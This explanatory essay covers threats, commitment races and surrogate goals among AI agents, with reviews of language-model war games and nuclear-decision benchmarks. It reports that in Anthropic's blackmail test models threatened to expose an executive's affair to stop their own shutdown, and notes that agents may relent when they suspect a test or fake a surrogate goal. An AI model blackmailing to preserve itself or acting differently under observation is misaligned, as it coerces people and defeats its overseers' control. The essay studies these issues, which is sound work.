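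The count also covers what opponents did, not whether the threatener punished a refusal. Payne addresses that question with a comparison of the models and some examples. GPT-5.2 made about seven times as many conditional threats as Claude but usually failed to act on them. In one game, it promised "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons. Claude was already using them on a limited scale, while GPT-5.2 was only announcing that it might. Claude threatened less often, but its actions matched its warnings more closely, and opponents took those warnings more seriously.

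GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without one, but won six of eight with one, and its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale. Gemini twice dismissed its nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before it attacked. A model that relents after refusals in one setting may therefore punish them in another. (Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the stories.)

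The simulation provides less evidence than its subject suggests about threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out. Under its rules, the side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and territory decides who wins. Escalation wears down both sides' forces and can set off accidents, but carrying out a threat may still improve the threatener's position. When it does, the threat is only a warning by Schelling's criterion. The models could also make concessions in eight ways, but none ever did. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard to choose, or that the models saw any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The instructions probably contributed, since several scenarios said that the state would lose its allies or invite further challenges if it backed down.

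### How much does role-play show?

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the Cold War setting might have prompted the models to imitate history. In response to the second concern, Payne points out that each model kept its own style whichever state it played. This makes it less likely that the models were simply imitating one side, but it doesn't show that they would behave the same way outside a war game.

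Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language. The models were deciding whether to attack, not whether to carry out a threat, but the results show that a launch rate from one version of a scenario may reveal little about the model.

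*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, in many variations, and repeated each prompt five times. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, and almost all of these chose the threat. GLM, for instance, chose a nuclear threat in 22 per cent of its answers and nuclear use in about 1 per cent. Each scenario stopped after one answer, so the benchmark does not measure what models do when a threat fails.

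It is also unclear why models escalate in these games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players played two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute. They conclude that we don't know what causes the escalation and should find out.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended war games can expose failures in language models but cannot show that a model is safe to use in planning or a crisis. One reason is that language models often decide the outcomes in these games as well as what the players attempt. Payne avoided that problem by using fixed rules to settle each turn. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues tested models of roughly the same generation as Payne's, so neither study shows whether the models of late 2026 would behave the same way.

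### Blackmail without a refusal

The best-known tests of threats by language models concern blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one version of the test.

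This shows that models will make threats without anyone asking them to. But a run counted as blackmail once the model had made the threat, and the executive never had a chance to refuse. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would expose the affair from one that was bluffing. It also gave the models no reward for succeeding, so it doesn't show that training favours blackmail as a policy.

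A refusal stage would need only one more email, in which the executive says the shutdown will go ahead whatever the model does. Revealing the affair would then no longer protect the model, and the experimenter could see whether the model revealed it anyway.

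## Why does checking moves one at a time miss the danger of a threat policy?

The blackmail tests ended before anyone could refuse. One might think this hardly matters, because theory already tells us what a capable agent would do next:

1. After a refusal, carrying out a costly threat is a dominated choice.
2. Capable agents avoid dominated choices.
3. So capable agents will not carry out costly threats.
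4. So nobody needs to fear costly threats from capable agents.

Checking moves one at a time assumes that an agent can improve each choice in its policy while everything else stays the same. This is true once the target has refused, because its answer can no longer change. Punishing is then dominated, and it is reasonable to expect capable agents to avoid options that are worse whatever anyone else does. But before the target answers, changing "punish" to "relent" in the policy also changes how many targets comply, provided that targets can tell the difference. A capable agent may therefore still punish, because visibly binding itself to do so beforehand is a choice that nothing dominates. An updateless threatener can reach the same policy without a commitment device.

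The last step would fail even if the threatener were certain to relent, because a successful bluff still costs the target 4.

### What a threat costs when it works

Suppose 80 per cent of targets comply with a threatener that punishes every refusal. The threatener averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3, and the target averages −0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = −5.2. Together they are 2.2 worse off than if nobody had made a threat.

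| Targets that comply | Punishments per 100 threats | Threatener's average | Target's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 1.5 | −7 | −5.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 3 | −5.2 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

A reviewer who checked the threatener's moves one at a time in the 80 per cent case would find 20 mistakes in 100 encounters, each lowering the threatener's payoff by 1. The reviewer would conclude that the threatener could have earned 320 instead of 300 by relenting every time. That would be right if the same 80 targets still complied. But if targets learned of the change, they would all refuse, and the threatener would earn nothing.

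When every target complies, the reviewer finds no mistakes and the log of executed punishments is empty, yet each target has lost 4 and the threatener earns more than in any other row. The number of punishments is therefore a poor measure of how well a threat policy is working, because it falls as the threatener's income rises.

A check for waste would also miss the problem. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, describes carrying out threats as inefficient, since the threatener uses resources to cause harm and may face retaliation or legal action. In the running game, each punishment destroys 11 units between the two sides. If the target always complies, nothing is destroyed, and the sum in the last column is zero because the threatener gains whatever the target loses.

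### When judging single moves gives the right answer

The reviewer's method is sound if the policy can't affect how targets respond. This is the case when targets can't see the policy, the encounter happens only once and nobody else will hear about it, and the threatener can relent without penalty. Causal and updateless reasoners then agree that the threatener should relent.

Some real threats aren't worth carrying out. A stranger who emails thousands of people, threatening to publish embarrassing recordings unless they pay, gains nothing by publishing anything about someone who ignored the message. Recipients don't know the stranger's policy and won't hear what happened to one another. Some may pay out of fear, but someone who expects the stranger not to follow through is reasoning correctly.

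The verdict also holds if the policy increases compliance a little, but not enough to make up for what the threatener loses by punishing. The argument for dismissing threats that hurt the threatener to carry out therefore depends on an empirical claim about what targets can find out, and we have to check that claim for the agents in question.

### Staging a refusal

If a threat works, the target never refuses, so a tester has to stage a refusal to learn how the threatener would respond. Calvano and colleagues did this with their pricing programs.

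In the running game, a tester can detect the threat policy with a few staged refusals. Compliance becomes worthwhile for the target when the threatener punishes 40 per cent of refusals, and a threatener that does so has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through ten refusals without punishing any. But if the penalty reduced the target's payoff by 1,000 instead of 10, a 0.4 per cent risk of punishment would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. The tester would need about 750 refusals for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one punishment. The worst penalties are therefore the hardest to find by this method, because the threatener can rely on them while almost never imposing them.

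Staged refusals also have to resemble real ones. An agent may relent when it suspects a test, or behave differently under a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's war games. An agent that only bluffs would pass the test without faking, because it really does relent when refused, but it would still collect 4 from every target that believed its threat. So the tester also needs to look at what the agent demands, what it says will follow a refusal, and whether others give in as a result.

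Another approach is to test which commitments an agent is willing to make, which doesn't require waiting for a threat to fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, plans to do this with language models. Its 2026 agenda lists several failures to look for, including models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, even when a user has asked for the commitment. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes in more detail how to run these tests and which failures are clear enough to count. The group thinks clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

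### Committing to refuse

Targets can also commit to a policy, such as refusing whatever happens. A threatener that knows its target has done this gets −1 if it binds itself and 0 if it stays free, so it makes no threat. The target's commitment works for the same reason as the threatener's, and each side does best if the other learns of that side's commitment before making its own. In the table below, a target that stays flexible pays a bound threatener and refuses a free one.

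| | Target stays flexible | Target binds itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener binds itself to punish | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Threatener stays free | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the target commits first and the threatener sees it, both get 0. If the threatener commits first and the target sees it, the result is (4, −4). If both commit without seeing each other, the target refuses and the threatener punishes, which gives (−1, −10), the worst outcome for both.

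This can happen even when both sides choose sensibly. Suppose a threatener will bind itself to its threat unless it sees that the target has committed. A target that tries to commit loses 10 if the threatener fails to see this in time, while a flexible target loses 4, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of being seen is above 60 per cent. Say the chance is 70 per cent and half of all targets try. Of every 100 targets, 35 visibly commit and the threatener leaves them alone. Of the other 65, 50 are flexible and 15 have committed unseen. The threatener can't tell these apart, but it gains about 2.8 per target on average by threatening them all. Fifteen encounters in 100 then end at (−1, −10).

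### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that an agent that looks only at the consequences it can still affect will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. Two of them are therefore in a race, each wanting to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. An agent that hears of a threat before settling its own policy has lost the race, even if it settles the policy years before the threatener acts.

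This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly because they use different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as an attack, and their commitments lead them to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both can lock in the demand before either learns that the demands add up to 120 per cent.

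One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would want to think longer but may still commit while they understand the situation poorly, because each would lose influence over the others by waiting. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas a program might do so by altering its code. Reputation also matters most when stakes are low. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying, but that reason weakens if a single threat is devastating enough. These arguments are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't establish how likely it is, and Kokotajlo is unsure whether it is a big problem.

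In the running game, refusing to look at what others have committed to protects a target only if threateners do look. A threatener can also bind itself without checking whether the target will refuse. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a weaker claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

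Making agents more transparent has mixed effects. Clifton points out that if one country monitors another closely, it is likely to notice the other building a doomsday device, which makes it less likely that both will commit without knowing about each other's commitment. But transparency also makes commitments more useful. In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, so there is less reason to do this when the other driver can't see.

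### Refusing some or all threats

A policy of always refusing can protect targets in general if enough of them adopt it. If a threatener has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a target's commitment, it stops gaining from threats against targets who show no commitment once about 93 per cent of targets have committed. Until then, a target that refuses a threatener who didn't see its commitment gets −10 instead of −4. Once the threat has arrived, refusing is the target's own version of a threat that harms whoever carries it out, so the same arguments about whether following through is rational apply.

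The policy also requires the target to distinguish threats from warnings. If a landlord says he will evict tenants who don't pay, and would rather let the flat to someone else, he is giving a warning by Schelling's criterion. A tenant who refuses to pay on principle will be evicted. A threatener can exploit this by delegating the punishment to an agent who profits from it, which makes the threat look like a warning. To keep threats unprofitable, the target would have to consider why the threatener chose that agent.

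A milder policy is to give in at random, but too rarely for threats to be profitable. In the running game, the threatener breaks even when one target in five complies. If a target gives in 19 per cent of the time, the threatener averages 0.19 × 4 − 0.81 × 1 = −0.05, so a threatener that knows this won't threaten it. If one does anyway, the target averages −8.86, slightly better than the −10 it would get by always refusing. The benefit is larger when the threatener loses more by punishing. If it lost 16 instead of 1, the target could give in 79 per cent of the time and average −5.26 when threatened.

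This policy works especially well in bargaining. A responder in the ultimatum game who considers 5 out of 10 fair but is offered 4 can accept with a probability slightly less than five in six. The proposer, who would keep 6 if the responder accepts, then averages just below 5 and gains nothing by offering less than half. Two players who disagree slightly about what is fair would still reach a deal most of the time.

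To choose the rate, the target must know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the threatener really loses 0.5 by punishing instead of 1, it makes an average profit of about 0.36 against a target that gives in 19 per cent of the time. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much punishing would hurt them, the reverse of the bluff that Schelling described. The policy also can't deter a threatener that committed before learning about it, perhaps after reasonably guessing that the target would give in more often.

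### Giving the threatener a harmless target

*Surrogate goals* are meant to reduce the damage from threats that fail, without requiring anyone to give up a bargaining position. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate surrogate goals with an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just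 as likely to persuade the agent, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

In the running game, suppose the threatener can burn 1 unit of its own instead of punishing, and the target's agent has a surrogate goal that makes it treat this as a loss of 10. If 80 per cent of agents still comply, the threatener still averages 3, but the target's average improves from −5.2 to −3.2 because refusals no longer hurt it. If the two sides make incompatible commitments, the result is (−1, 0) instead of (−1, −10). But if every target complies, each still loses 4, so surrogate goals don't reduce the harm from successful extortion.

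The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. The agent has a reason to fake this, because it loses nothing by refusing a harmless threat. If the threatener suspects faking, it will go back to threatening real harm. Even if the agent is honest and cares equally about the surrogate and original goals, the threatener is indifferent between the two threats. Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but a threatener that failed to notice the surrogate goal would then face an agent more likely to refuse than before.

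One study tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, which here means treating a threat to burn money like a threat of real harm. It used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either real harm or burning an equal amount of money, sampled each model's answers 20 times per scenario, and compared how often the model gave in to the two threats. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it further on suitable examples worked much better, as did a method that used three prompts. The first had the model detect a surrogate threat, the second had it rewrite that threat as the ordinary threat it stood for, and the third asked it to respond to the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects on other behaviour, such as how eagerly models tried to stop money burning when nobody was making a threat.

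The experiment shows that a model can respond to the two kinds of threat in nearly the same way. It included no threatener that could choose between them, so it doesn't show that threats would move to the surrogate. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the matching response is harder to identify when the target has other options, such as answering negative advertising with its own campaign. They did the extra training on GPT-3.5 in 2024, so newer models might do better with simple instructions.

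### Improvements that nobody has to bargain over

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies another kind, called *renegotiation*. Each side submits a program that bargains as it would have anyway, but if the result would be a wasteful conflict, the programs switch to an outcome better for both sides.

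It is hard to choose that outcome without changing how the sides bargain. In the running game, replacing (−1, −10) with (0, 0) would help both sides, but a target who expected this would always refuse. If the programs instead gave the threatener all 11 units saved, the result would be (10, −10), and the threatener would hope for a refusal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by keeping the same strategic structure. The players first play a *token game*, in which their moves are only symbols, and commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result. Each player's new payoffs must be a stretched or shifted copy of the old ones, so that players have reason to play as before. If every result is at least as good for everyone as it was before, and some result is better for someone, they can all accept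 the change without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. This matters in a game like Chicken, where two drivers who each expect to win would both reject a coin toss.

Their theorem implies that the running game has no improvement of this kind if the only possible payments are between the two players. The outcomes (4, −4) and (0, 0) already have the highest possible total, so changing either would hurt someone. Both must therefore stay fixed, which gives two fixed points on each player's payoff scale. Two points determine the whole scale, so (−1, −10) can't change either.

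Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to bring in an outsider. The players agree that if the token game ends in punishment, they will avoid the real punishment and pay the 11 units saved to whoever holds a certain security. They also make payments between themselves so that they still end up at −1 and −10. They sell the security in advance and split the price. A buyer who expects punishment in 20 per cent of encounters would pay up to 2.2, or 1.1 for each player. At 80 per cent compliance, the sale raises the threatener's average to 4.1 and the target's to −4.1. The solution assumes that money can make up for any harm in the game and that the sale doesn't affect how the players then behave.

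As the threatener's gain in this example suggests, threateners who expect such arrangements to soften the results of conflict may make more threats or larger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part doesn't lead the others to bargain harder. One condition it considers is that an agent's demands should be the same as if the other side had refused to take part. A stricter one is that they should be the same as if the agent had known of that refusal before setting its demands. An agent could meet the first condition by demanding 60 per cent from everyone, but fail the second if it would have asked for only 50 per cent had it known conflict would be real.

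DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which agents would each choose to take part. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, these results assume that agents commit simultaneously and can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments. Agents may also prefer different improvements, which gives them a new bargaining problem. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing between them harder.

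An AI can also lose the option of adopting a surrogate goal before it uses it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. This seemingly sensible rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human was available to approve it. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, expecting a surrogate goal to protect it later, has less reason to keep those demands modest.
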